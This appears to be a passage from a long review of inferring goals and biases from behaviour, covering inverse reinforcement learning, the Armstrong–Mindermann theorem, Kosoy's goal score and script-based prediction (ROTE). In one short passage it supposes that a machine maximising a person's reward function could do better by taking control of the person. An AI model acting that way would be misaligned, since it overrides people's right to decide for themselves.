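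They also compared systematic errors with random ones. The method worked much better when the arm reliably reached for the wrong place than when it often moved at random, as long as the right place could be worked out from the wrong one. A learner that has seen the pattern can reverse it, even if the arm always goes to the mirror image of its goal, whereas random movement destroys some of the information about the goal.

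The method needs known rewards, and it works only if people behave the same way when it is used as they did in the training examples. Chan and colleagues point out that real people's rewards are hard to obtain because an experimenter has to infer them from what people do or say, and biases may distort both. Assigning people a goal avoids this problem, but the observer must then assume that they pursue their own goals in the same way as the assigned one.

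A similar problem affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train language models on people's judgements of responses. Some researchers fit a single β to account for biased feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead varies β with the individual response, because a low β for a whole scenario would also discount the judgements of people who avoided the bias. This is a compromise between modelling errors as noise and modelling them as bias, since a β near 0 gives a suspect judgement little weight but doesn't correct it.

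### Deriving many biases from one limit

Psychologists have reported dozens of biases. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, complain that the mental shortcuts proposed to explain them are now so numerous that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. They suggest deriving the shortcuts from limited time and mental capacity. A *resource-rational* person uses the shortcut h with the highest value of

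E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of using h]

where E stands for the expected value and u for the utility of the outcome. The analyst first states the problem that the mind has to solve, then specifies the available mental operations and their costs, and works out the best shortcut. If its predictions don't match people's behaviour, the analyst revises the assumptions and tries again.

Suppose that comparing the two roads carefully would improve the walker's choice by 0.5 on average but require effort equivalent to a loss of 0.8. The walker should then take the usual road without thinking. It should still compare carefully when choosing a house, even if that takes the same effort, because much more is at stake. A separate "habit bias" would need a further clause to explain why the walker follows habit when choosing a road but not when choosing a house.

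Lieder and Griffiths trace a range of known biases to such limits. A person who hopes to win at least $5 may accept the second of seven gambles without looking at the rest, which makes sense if looking takes effort. People who can consider only a few outcomes may do best to consider the most extreme ones. This could explain both the fear of flying, which looks like too much caution, and the purchase of lottery tickets, which looks like too little.

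The theory can also turn out wrong. In some experiments, people earn points by judging whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. Researchers have calculated how long people should watch to earn points as fast as possible, and they watch for longer than that. Lieder and Griffiths themselves think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues built a limit of this sort into goal inference in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). Their planner searches for a way to its goal until a randomly drawn budget runs out, carries out the partial plan, and then searches again. In one puzzle, an agent wants one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that hasn't planned far enough may use its first key to get closer to the blue gem, without realising that it needed to collect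 two other keys. Methods that assume every goal is achievable can't interpret this failure. An observer that models the agent as a limited planner infers from the wasted key that the agent wanted the blue gem.

Two parameters describe the search budget and a third describes how random the search is. Together with a rule of thumb for estimating the distance to the goal, they account for detours, backtracking and dead ends. On ten routes, six of which were inefficient or failed, the observer's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the average judgements of human subjects, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann observer. The Boltzmann observer did badly when the agent turned back for a key it had missed. A planner that replans has a reason to turn back, but an observer that assumes noise in single actions can mistake the move for a slip.

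This pilot had only eight human judges. But the method also worked when five people controlled the agent and nobody knew how they planned. Three quarters of the way through, it ranked the right goal first in 79 per cent of the gem puzzles, which had three possible goals, and in 73 per cent of a set of word puzzles, which had five.

More recent work considers other limits. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) draws on resource rationality to estimate biases in what people attend to. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers limited experience, with an observer inferring the rewards of someone who is still learning to obtain them. Inexperience can then explain early mistakes without a special bias. If the walker moved to the town last week, its first few detours are weak evidence of its tastes.

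### Whether enough biases can fit anything

A critic can object that an observer with a long list of biases never has to give up a claim about the walker's goal. If temptation doesn't explain a detour, the observer can attribute it to a false belief about traffic. If the walker still detours after hearing a traffic report, the observer can suppose that it forgot the report.

Part of the answer is that a bias with a fixed strength rules out some behaviour. In the doughnut example, a person with k = 1 who is two steps from the café will resist the doughnut if the café is worth more than 30. If the walker's temptation comes from hyperbolic discounting, it should weaken at a predictable rate as the bakery gets further from the fork. If the walker turns off just as readily for a bakery a mile away, something other than hyperbolic discounting explains the choice.

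Bayesian inference also penalises flexible explanations, because an explanation that could fit many routes assigns less probability to the one that occurred. When Evans and colleagues used their model to compare explanations of the doughnut trip, temptation scored below false belief and plain preference. Temptation produces that route only within a narrow range of tastes, such as 16 to 30 in the example, and most other values predict a different route.

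Resource rationality keeps the list of biases short by explaining many of them with one set of assumptions about the resources that thinking uses. This works only if the assumptions stay fixed, because an analyst who revises them after every failed prediction has as much freedom to fit the behaviour as one who keeps adding biases.

The objection has force when nothing restricts the planner, as Shah and colleagues found when they ran Algorithm 2 without first training the network on an optimal agent. The planner and the rewards could then take almost any form that fitted the behaviour. For the optimal demonstrator, this version predicted 72 per cent of actions on grids with rearranged walls, compared with 64 per cent for the full algorithm. But it had learned almost nothing about the goal, and acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum, compared with 88.5 per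 cent for the full algorithm. The full algorithm recovered the goal because the researchers had assumed that the demonstrator was nearly optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without some such assumption, any goal can fit the behaviour.

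## The argument that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

Christiano argued informally that no record of behaviour, however long, would remove the need for assumptions about the planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann turned a similar argument into theorems.

Christiano's lookup table gives the observer complete data on a person's behaviour, and he also allowed the observer unlimited computing power. He thought the problem would still be very hard, even if the person were making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe. Researchers usually improve a model by making it more accurate, but a complete table is already fully accurate and still does not show which decisions are mistakes.

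He thought simple error models had been good enough so far because researchers used them on narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational. He doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also thought that a model of human imperfections would probably be no easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He did not count on cognitive science for the answer either. He thought any principled answer to what the human brain optimises would probably be something like reproductive success, which is not what a helper wants to know. Cognitive scientists might also conclude that the question was badly defined.

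### Every goal fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann likewise assume that the observer already knows the complete policy, and also how the environment works. In their setting the policy gives one action for each situation, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and any function from reward functions to policies counts as a planner. Their first theorem has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
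- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π for every R. The second part restates the definition of a planner being able to produce a policy.

The proof is trivial, as they say, but it has serious consequences. Suppose someone claims that the walker's goal is to stay as far from bread as possible. This goal fits the observed behaviour if we pair it with a planner that takes the long road when the bakery is open and the short road when it is closed, whatever the walker wants. The same planner would work for a walker who wants to be rained on. The policy therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only planners that could not produce it under any reward function.

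The same gap appears if the observer works with probabilities. The probability of the policy given a goal is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. An observer who has no view about which planners are likely has no values for P(p), and so cannot work out how well any goal explains the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of David Hume's claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, unless one adds a further premise.

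Researchers already knew of milder ways in which behaviour fails to determine a reward function. Doubling every reward changes neither an agent's choices nor the order of its preferences, so this ambiguity is harmless. Observing an optimal agent in enough different environments removes other ambiguities. New environments do not help when the agent's rationality is unknown, because a planner that ignores the reward function can also specify the agent's actions in each of them.

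This ambiguity does not limit prediction, because every compatible pair of planner and reward function yields the same policy. It becomes a problem when a machine tries to maximise the reward function from one of these pairs without the planner.

### How badly a helper can go wrong

The *regret* of a policy is the reward that someone loses by following it instead of the best policy:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

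Here V*(R) is the expected total reward under the best policy for R, and V(π, R) is the expected total under π. To measure the possible damage, Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines whose reward signal may be corrupt. Whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the greatest regret possible:

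max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Comparing a reward function with its negative shows why. If R is the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, the machine's policy falls short of the best under R by some part of that gap. Under −R the best and worst policies change places, so the machine's policy falls short by the rest of the gap. The two shortfalls add up to the whole gap, so one of them must be at least half of it.

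Suppose a helper has to choose a road on the walker's behalf for one evening. The right road is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, but the helper has no idea which is which. If it commits to either road, it may get 2 less than the right road would have given. If it tosses a coin, it gets 0 on average, which is 1 less than the right road, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average shortfall.

This is a worst case, and a helper would not necessarily do so badly with the goals people are likely to have. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 NeurIPS submission also saw little novelty in the result, since the unknown planner has the same role as the unknown corruption in the earlier theorem. The reviewer advised them to emphasise their argument about simplicity, which was new.

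### Simple but useless descriptions of the walker

Theorems of this kind usually pose little problem if we treat simple hypotheses as more probable than complicated ones. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, but a scientist who prefers simple curves can still predict the next point. One might hope that the same preference would favour a simpler explanation over a goal of avoiding bread paired with a planner that ignores the goal.

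Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. A simplicity prior gives the object a weight of 2 to the power −K, so each extra bit halves the weight. They construct several pairs that are simple but useless to a helper. The table applies these pairs to a walker who takes the long road whenever the bakery is open.

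| Pair | Bakery open: value of long road, short road | Bakery closed: value of long road, short road | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants bread | 2, 0 | −1, 0 | Higher value |
| Indifferent planner, no goal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows the policy whatever the values |
| Greedy planner, reward for following the policy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Higher value |
| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for following the policy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lower value |
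| Wants bread, with both signs flipped | −2, 0 | 1, 0 | Lower value |

All five pairs produce the same walks. With the indifferent planner, the walker wants nothing, so a helper has nothing to do. With the greedy planner, which looks only at the immediate reward, the walker wants to do exactly what it does, so a helper should keep it to its routine. With the anti-greedy planner, every step the walker takes is a mistake, so a helper should prevent every step. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three pairs degenerate.

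The sign-flipped pair fully describes a walker who dislikes bread, enjoys the extra distance and always picks the road it likes less. A helper who believed this would keep bread out of the house. Every pair of a reward function R and a planner p has such a counterpart, which replaces R with −R and p with −p, where (−p)(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs cancel, so both pairs produce the same behaviour.

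### How much a preference for simplicity excludes

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs are simple by building them from the simplest compatible pair. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy, and adding a little code around the policy gives a degenerate pair. For example, the reward function for the greedy planner returns 1 if an action is the one in the policy and 0 if it is not. The greedy planner needs only a loop that goes through the actions and keeps track of the best one so far. Ordinary programming languages can express each of these operations briefly, so a degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair.

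"Slightly" here means by at most a constant, c. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the operations never add more than c bits to a pair. They need this condition because complexity depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible account of a person and every other account takes millions of characters. For any two languages, the complexities of an object differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. How to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

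In a c-reasonable language they prove two results:

- Proposition 7: the three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with the policy.
- Proposition 8: any compatible pair (p, R) is within c bits of its sign-flipped counterpart (−p, −R).

They describe pairs within c bits of each other as having "comparable complexity", but a simplicity prior may give those pairs very different probabilities. A gap of c bits gives odds of 2ᶜ to 1, which is about 1,000 to 1 for 10 bits and about a million to 1 for 20 bits. In a language that uses 8 bits per character, 13 extra characters of code add 104 bits, and the odds exceed 10³¹ to 1. So if the sensible pair happened to be the shortest, the prior could give almost no probability to the degenerate pairs made from it, and Proposition 7 would still be true.

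The submitted version guaranteed only that the degenerate pairs were among the N simplest pairs, where N grew exponentially with the constant c. The reviewer who questioned the novelty of the regret bound therefore asked for an upper limit on c. The final paper leaves it to intuition how low c must be.

In most uses of Kolmogorov complexity, a constant of this sort matters little because enough data will outweigh it. But these pairs predict the same action in every situation, so no observation can change the odds that the language initially sets between them.

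Comparing descriptions by their length in bits weakens Proposition 8 less than Proposition 7. "Take the road with the higher value; bread 3, extra distance −1", which describes a walker who wants bread, is no longer than "take the road with the lower value; bread −3, extra distance 1", which describes one who dislikes it. The choice of language could make either description shorter, for reasons unrelated to the walker. The first would be shorter in a language with a built-in command for finding a maximum but none for finding a minimum, and the second in a language designed for minimising.

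Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. One could penalise slow programs, which would count against the greedy planner because it has to consult the policy once for every available action, or twice instead of once for the walker. But a common measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so doubling the running time adds only one bit, and the indifferent planner avoids even that. Measuring only the reward function favours the indifferent planner's pair, whose reward is always 0, while measuring only the planner favours the greedy one. Some people suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner on some days and the greedy planner on others.

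### The conjecture that the sensible account is longer

A simplicity prior favours the degenerate pairs only if the reasonable pair is clearly longer than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but their support for this is mostly qualitative. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They don't define this formally, and point out that a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem.

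Human biases are more complicated than they seem. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of their behaviour has to include the size of the effect for each product, and perhaps for each person.

Picking out one sensible pair of goals and biases also requires choices that the behaviour does not settle, because people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions in a survey can also alter what people report about their own values. Identifying the pair therefore takes information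 about whoever is judging, as well as about the policy.

Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour and have not found one. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as an indication, though not a proof, that no such way exists.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that these arguments do not establish the conjecture. The shortest program that generates the policy may consist of the sensible planner and the sensible reward function. If so, each degenerate pair would contain the sensible pair plus some extra code, because each degenerate pair contains the policy. A search that started with the shortest programs would then reach the sensible pair first.

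Suppose the walker lives in a city full of bakeries and faces 10,000 situations with two roads in each. A list of its choices takes 10,000 bits. For an observer who has the map, a rule for picking the better road, together with one value for bread and one for distance, might take 300 bits. The shortest description of the indifferent planner then computes the policy from the goal, using the same 300 bits plus a few more. In the original town, with ten situations, a list takes ten bits and is probably shorter than any account that mentions bread. Kokotajlo's reply is therefore more convincing for a system that serves its goal in many different situations.

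He also answered the supporting arguments. The complexity of human biases proves little, he argued, because a policy that contains those biases is complex too. A pair can contain more information than the policy without needing a longer program, since any program that generates the policy contains more information than the policy alone. He argued that the length of the search also proves little, because physicists have not finished theirs either.

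His main comparison also came from physics, which explains events by laws and initial conditions. A critic could construct degenerate explanations there in the same way, either by putting the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and having the laws do nothing, or by starting with a void and writing the history into the laws. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide in physics.

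Armstrong answered that excluding the three degenerate pairs takes only about two bits of information, but that other pairs remain that are almost as degenerate. An observer who excludes all of those as well has more or less specified the sensible pair by hand.

Armstrong's other answer was that a sensible pair not only generates the policy but also determines which actions are mistakes. For example, offering more for a bottle of wine because of an irrelevant number is a mistake, while offering more for better chocolate is not. Under the degenerate pairs, a person is either never mistaken or always mistaken, which takes almost no information to state. The program for the sensible pair has to generate both the policy and this pattern of mistakes, so it will be longer than the shortest program for the policy unless the mistakes follow from the policy in some simple way. Armstrong accepted that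 there might be such a way, but took the failure to find one as evidence against it.

Kokotajlo objected that this argument assumed what it was meant to prove. If the shortest program for the policy is already the sensible pair, it includes the pattern of mistakes, which adds no further length. Neither of them could show whether this is true of human beings. Kokotajlo objected to the argument more than to its conclusion, since he suspected that simplicity would turn out to be insufficient, partly because the shortest account of a human mind may have many components and no clean division into a planner and a reward function.

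The comparison with physics fails when someone has to help the walker. A physicist can use either of two theories that agree about every possible experiment, but a helper has to choose between the two accounts of the walker, because one implies buying bread and the other implies keeping it away. Sign-flipping therefore remains a problem even if Kokotajlo is right about the degenerate pairs.

A simplicity prior may also select a sensible account that is false. "It wants bread" is shorter than "it wants to get home, but the smell of bread draws it onto the long road", so the prior favours the first account whichever is true. Kokotajlo discussed someone who professes to care about the poor but gives little, and does so conspicuously. The simpler account is that this person wants to appear to care, and Kokotajlo was inclined to think it might well be correct. That may be true of many such donors,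 but the same reasoning would imply that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit just likes smoking.

### Premises that would settle the goal

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share premises that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these premises *normative assumptions*, and there are several candidates.

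| Premise | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|
| People choose what they prefer | Someone who misses an achievable goal did not want it |
| People are close to rational | Errors are small or rare enough not to hide the goal |
| Apparent biases were the best use of a limited mind in the surroundings where it evolved | Human goals are roughly the same as evolution's |
| People judge each other's errors correctly | It is clear whose judgement counts, and how to ask for it |
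| People describe their own goals truthfully | They are sincere and know what they want |
| A system's internal workings reveal its goal | The observer can tell what the internal states stand for |

Economists use the premise at the top of the table to infer preferences from choices. It is often an acceptable approximation, but it rules out the possibility that the walker is giving in to temptation. Assuming that people are *close* to rational leaves room for some errors, and Shah and colleagues used this assumption to learn biases from data. The assumption rules out a walker who hates bread and always chooses badly, but not the greedy planner's pair, under which the walker is perfectly rational, so it needs a second premise about what people are likely to want.

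Asking people about their goals does not settle the question, because speech is part of the policy. An indifferent planner can produce the sentence "if I were more rational, I would be exercising now" as easily as any other action. An observer can treat the sentence as evidence of a goal, and of an error in pursuing it, only if they already assume that people usually mean such things and are usually right about themselves.

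Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the premise about internal workings with Alice, the poker player who may want Bob's money or may want to flatter him by losing. They write a short program for each motive. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls Bob's bet if the chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if the chance is *below* a half. Both programs call in the example hand, but anyone who reads the code can see which Alice wants to win. The code reveals her motive only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, which is harder to establish for a brain or a trained AI system than for a program with clearly labelled variables.

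A helper also needs a premise about manipulation. Suppose the baker starts piping the smell of bread to the fork, and a walker who used to go straight home now takes the long road. The walker may want bread whenever there is a smell at the fork, or it may want to get home as much as ever and the baker has overridden its goal. Both accounts fit the walker's policy before and after the change. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest counting an influence as overriding someone's goals if it puts them in situations where they act badly by their own reward function.

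They found an unwelcome consequence of this definition. Because people are not fully rational, a machine that maximises a person's reward function can often do better by taking control of the person than by letting them make their own mistakes. A planner and a reward function do not represent a person's interest in deciding for themselves, so accounting for that interest would require yet another premise.

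### A formal definition of an agent's goal

Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, argues that behaviour can reveal a goal after all, provided that the system is agentic enough. Kosoy, who is working on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, proposes a score for how strongly a policy π pursues some goal. A simplified version, which fixes the agent's prior beliefs in advance, is

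g₀(π) = max over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ]

U is a utility function, which assigns a value to each complete history of actions and observations. The minimum is taken over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π according to U. The score is high when U takes few bits to state but every such policy takes many. The agent's goal is then any U whose score is the highest or close to it.

Suppose the shortest program for a policy takes 5,000 bits. If a goal takes 200 bits to state, and no shorter policy serves it as well, the score is 5,000 − 200 = 4,800. A reward for following the policy takes about 5,000 bits to state, because it has to contain the policy. The policy itself serves this reward perfectly, so the shortest policy that does so takes at most 5,000 bits, and the score is about 0. The greedy planner's pair therefore scores lower than the sensible one.

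The formula also excludes the sign-flipped goal, −U. If the policy serves U very well, almost any other policy serves −U better, including some that take only a few bits to write. But the formula excludes −U only because it leaves out the possibility that a system is good at defeating its own purposes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption, though a modest one. Kosoy's proposal does not contradict their theorem, because it adds a premise that the theorem leaves out.

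The premise works poorly for systems with strong biases. If the walker wants to get home but gives in to temptation, the policy "always take the short road" is very short and gets it home sooner than its actual behaviour does. Getting home therefore scores below zero as an explanation, even if it is the walker's true goal. Getting bread scores little better, because the policy "take the long road if the bakery is open" is about as short as any statement of that goal. By this formula, such a simple system has no clear goal. Kosoy would probably accept this, since she thinks there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock.

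The formula could also give a low score to a policy that pursues its goal extremely well, if its program is short. A program that tries every possible plan and picks the best one is short, although it may take longer than the age of the universe to run. For this reason, Kosoy regards the present formula as a toy model and expects a realistic version to count computing time as well as program length.

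She also conjectured that the behaviour of AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that predicts the world using a simplicity prior, determines its utility function almost completely. Any two utility functions that made the same AIXI policy optimal would have to agree locally up to a change of scale and a constant. The conjecture is false as she first stated it. If the agent never performs some action, setting the value of everything that could follow that action to 0 changes the utility function but still gives the agent no reason to perform it, so its behaviour stays the same. Kosoy acknowledged the mistake and thinks another version may be true. Even that version would cover only agents that make no errors.

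## Rules and scripts without goals

An observer who cannot find a system's goal can describe its steps instead. The day rule describes the walker this way, without treating any evening as a mistake. Some researchers want to describe much of human behaviour like this, because the usual goal models include calculations that people do not perform.

### The "as if" objection

Most economists who model people as maximising utility follow Milton Friedman in holding that people choose *as if* they calculated it, without actually doing so. Behavioural economists set out to replace this as-if model with a more realistic one, but Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) argue in *As-If Behavioral Economics* that behavioural economists mostly added parameters to it.

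Berg and Gigerenzer describe a "repair program" that began in the eighteenth century. Mathematicians had held that the rational choice between gambles was the one with the highest average payoff. The St Petersburg paradox, a gamble with an infinite average payoff that few people would pay much to play, made this hard to believe, so Daniel Bernoulli replaced amounts of money with their utilities. In the 1950s Maurice Allais described choices that no set of utilities could explain. Kahneman and Tversky's *prospect theory* then also replaced probabilities with weights that exaggerate small chances. Each of these models still had people multiply the value of each outcome by its probability or weight and add up the results.

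Hyperbolic discounting is another of their examples. In the economist David Laibson's version, one extra parameter reduces the weight of everything that happens after the present. The person in the model still considers every feasible pattern of future consumption, adds up each one's weighted utilities, and picks the best. So the model explains weakness of will as the result of a slightly altered calculation that no real person could carry out.

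Berg and Gigerenzer also think some of the explanations are circular. If someone splits a sum of money equally with a stranger, an economist can infer that this person puts some weight on other people's payoffs, and then cite that weight to explain the split. Berg and Gigerenzer add that they knew of no study in which people who broke the axioms of rational choice earned less, lived shorter lives or were less happy. An economist who calls such departures errors is therefore assuming that people aim to be consistent with the axioms, which they may not.

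This objection is strong against claims to describe how people think, but weaker against inverse reinforcement learning, where a planner only has to connect goals to actions correctly. A planner with unrealistic steps can still lead an observer to the right goal, as long as it also gives the right actions for the other goals the person might have had. But an observer who doesn't know the real steps will find it hard to check whether the planner meets this condition.

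### A rule for choosing between gambles

The *priority heuristic*, which Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed in 2006, describes choice without utilities or weights. For two gambles in which nobody can lose money, it has three steps:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
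2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble whose minimum is less likely.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

The heuristic rounds the tenth to a convenient number such as 100, 200 or 500. Here is how it handles two pairs of gambles that Kahneman and Tversky gave their subjects.

| Step | 4,000 with an 80% chance, or 3,000 for certain | 4,000 with a 20% chance, or 3,000 with a 25% chance |
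|---|---|---|
| Minimum gains | 0 and 3,000 differ by more than 500, so take the certain 3,000 | 0 and 0, so go on |
| Probabilities of the minimum | Not needed | 80% and 75% differ by less than 10 points, so go on |
| Maximum gains | Not needed | 4,000 beats 3,000, so take the 20% chance |
| What most people chose | The certain 3,000 (80% of them) | The 20% chance of 4,000 (65%) |

Nobody who maximises expected utility would make both of these choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring the certain 3,000 means that

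u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

while preferring the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 means that 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), or

u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000)

Prospect theory resolves the contradiction by distorting the probabilities. In the heuristic, people simply stop at a different step.

The heuristic also did well in a small test of prediction. Berg and Gigerenzer report that it predicted 85 per cent of the majority choices on 100 pairs of gambles, with no adjustable parameters. A later version of prospect theory, which has five adjustable parameters, matched 99 per cent when researchers fitted them to those same choices, but only 75 per cent with the values Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. Researchers have since compared such models on far larger sets of choices, but the drop from 99 to 75 per cent still shows that a close fit is weak evidence for a goal account with several adjustable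 biases.

Evidence about where people look went against the heuristic. Someone who follows it compares the two minimum gains and then their probabilities, while someone who weighs each outcome by its chance has a reason to look back and forth between an outcome and its probability. *Process Models Deserve Process Data* (Johnson, 2008) reports that people often moved between outcomes and their probabilities, which the heuristic fails to account for. Some of these moves may belong to a first reading of the gambles, before any choosing. But the heuristic was supposed to improve on prospect theory mainly by describing the steps people take, and it loses that advantage if they take different ones.

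Birnbaum (2010) also found that people's choices systematically violated properties that rules of this kind imply. If people check features in a fixed order and stop at the first large difference, small differences should never add up, and the effect of one feature should not depend on another. The priority heuristic also predicts circular preferences, in which people choose gamble A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, but E over A. Fixed values for the gambles could not produce such a circle, so it would be the clearest sign of a rule with no stable goal behind it. Brandstätter and colleagues cite a set of choices in which the majority preferences formed one. Birnbaum searched for the circles that one rule of this family predicts, but his data did not confirm them.

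Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, applies Berg and Gigerenzer's charge to the heuristic itself. Its designers say that people do not use it when one gamble has an expected value at least twice that of the other. To find out whether the heuristic applies, a person would therefore have to work out both expected values, which is the kind of calculation it was meant to avoid. Moscati accepts "as if" models if they help researchers to predict and explain choices. On his view, leaving out the goal does not by itself make a description more realistic, and the description should be judged by what it predicts.

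### Writing a program for each agent

Brandstätter and colleagues designed one rule by hand for one kind of choice. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) automate the search for rules. They start from the observation that much everyday behaviour follows scripts. For example, an observer can predict what someone will do on a pedestrian crossing without knowing where that person is going or what they believe.

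Their method is called ROTE, short for Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables. A language model reads a record of what an agent observed and did, and writes up to 30 short Python programs that might have produced it. The prompt asks for programs that switch between a limited number of internal states and always act the same way in the same circumstances. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayesian inference:

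P(program | record) ∝ P(program) × Π P(aᵢ | oᵢ, program)

P(program) is the probability that the language model gave to the program's text when writing it. The product runs over the steps in the record, where oᵢ is what the agent observed and aᵢ is what it did. Each program gives a probability of 1 − ε to the action it predicts and divides the remaining ε equally among the others. To make a prediction, ROTE runs the programs on the current situation, adds up the weights of the programs that predict each action, and picks the action with the highest total.

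The error rate ε keeps one surprising action from ruling out a good program. Suppose ε is 0.1 and there are six possible actions, so the predicted action has probability 0.9 and each of the others has 0.02. Each step that one program predicts correctly and another doesn't then favours the first by 45 to 1. If two programs start with equal weight, one that predicts 19 of 20 steps correctly ends up with about 91,000 times the weight of one that predicts 16 correctly.

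This noise term is cruder than the Boltzmann formula, because without a goal there is no way to measure how bad a mistake is. ROTE therefore treats a small detour and a walk in the wrong direction as equally likely mistakes.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in two environments. *Construction* is a grid with walls and coloured blocks, where an agent has six possible actions. Some of the agents were programs the researchers wrote, and people controlled the others. *Partnr* simulates homes and offices in which a language model directs a robot through chores such as tidying away toys. ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools the robot would use next.

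The paper compares ROTE with three other methods. Behaviour cloning trains a network to imitate recorded actions. The second method asks a language model for the next action. The third, AutoToM, uses a language model to suggest what the agent believes and wants, then uses Bayesian inverse planning to find the most likely action. The table gives each method's best accuracy across three language models, next to the accuracy of a random guess.

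| Agents observed | Random guess | AutoToM | Asking a language model | ROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written programs, several steps ahead | 17% | 20% | 34% | 52% |
| People, several steps ahead | 17% | 16% | 18% | 33% |
| Language-model agents, next tool | 5% | 5% | 33% | 54% |

ROTE also beat behaviour cloning in all three settings. Its column shows the best of four versions of the method, which gives it a slight advantage, but not enough to explain the gaps.

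After observing an agent for 20 steps in one grid, ROTE predicted its next ten actions in another without changing the programs or their weights. Its predictions were less accurate than in the original grid but more accurate than those of every other method. Once the programs exist, running them takes little compute, whereas AutoToM needs new text from a language model at each step.

For the human data, ten participants acted out ten scripts, and 25 others watched 20 steps of a performance and predicted the next five. Overall, ROTE predicted the performers about as well as these observers did. It did better than them on some repetitive scripts, such as moving in an L-shape, but much worse when the performer was patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The observers had the advantage of having already seen three other runs by the same agent, but Jha and colleagues still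 conclude that people are particularly good at predicting goal-directed behaviour.

### Goals inside the programs

The tests in *Construction* suited ROTE unusually well. The researchers built the ten agents as state machines, then asked the language model to write programs of much the same form. The human performers were not pursuing their own goals either, because the researchers had asked them to carry out the same ten scripts. Their behaviour is therefore little evidence of how often people follow scripts when left to themselves.

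*Partnr* is the fairer test because nobody wrote its agents as state machines. With ROTE's main language model, forcing the programs into strict state-machine form lowered accuracy on *Partnr* from 54 to 44 per cent. Another language model did slightly better with the strict form, but the difference was within the uncertainty. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit these agents better, despite AutoToM's poor result.

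That result is weak evidence against inferring goals. AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models on every set of agents. Random guessing would have done better, so it probably produced no usable answers. With the remaining model it did little better than guessing. All three models were small (8 to 16 billion parameters), and the baselines did not include a hand-built planner with known limits, like the one Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used for their gem puzzles. The experiment shows that small language models can write useful scripts more easily than they can infer goals this way.

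Some of the scripts also contain goals. Three of the ten hand-written agents use A* search, a standard method for finding shortest paths. One looks for a green block, picks it up and carries it to an empty corner. Another patrols the four corners of the grid but assigns a penalty to stepping on coloured blocks, so it keeps leaving the border to avoid them. A target, a penalty and a search for the best path amount to a reward function and a planner written in code. A program that predicts such an agent in every grid may well have to include the target too.

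A program that describes behaviour may or may not include a goal. "On Fridays take the short road" and "take the road with the higher value" are both programs, but only the second includes a goal that a helper can learn from. The language model sometimes attributed goals to agents that had none. One of its summaries suggested that a patrolling agent might be looking for a particular block.

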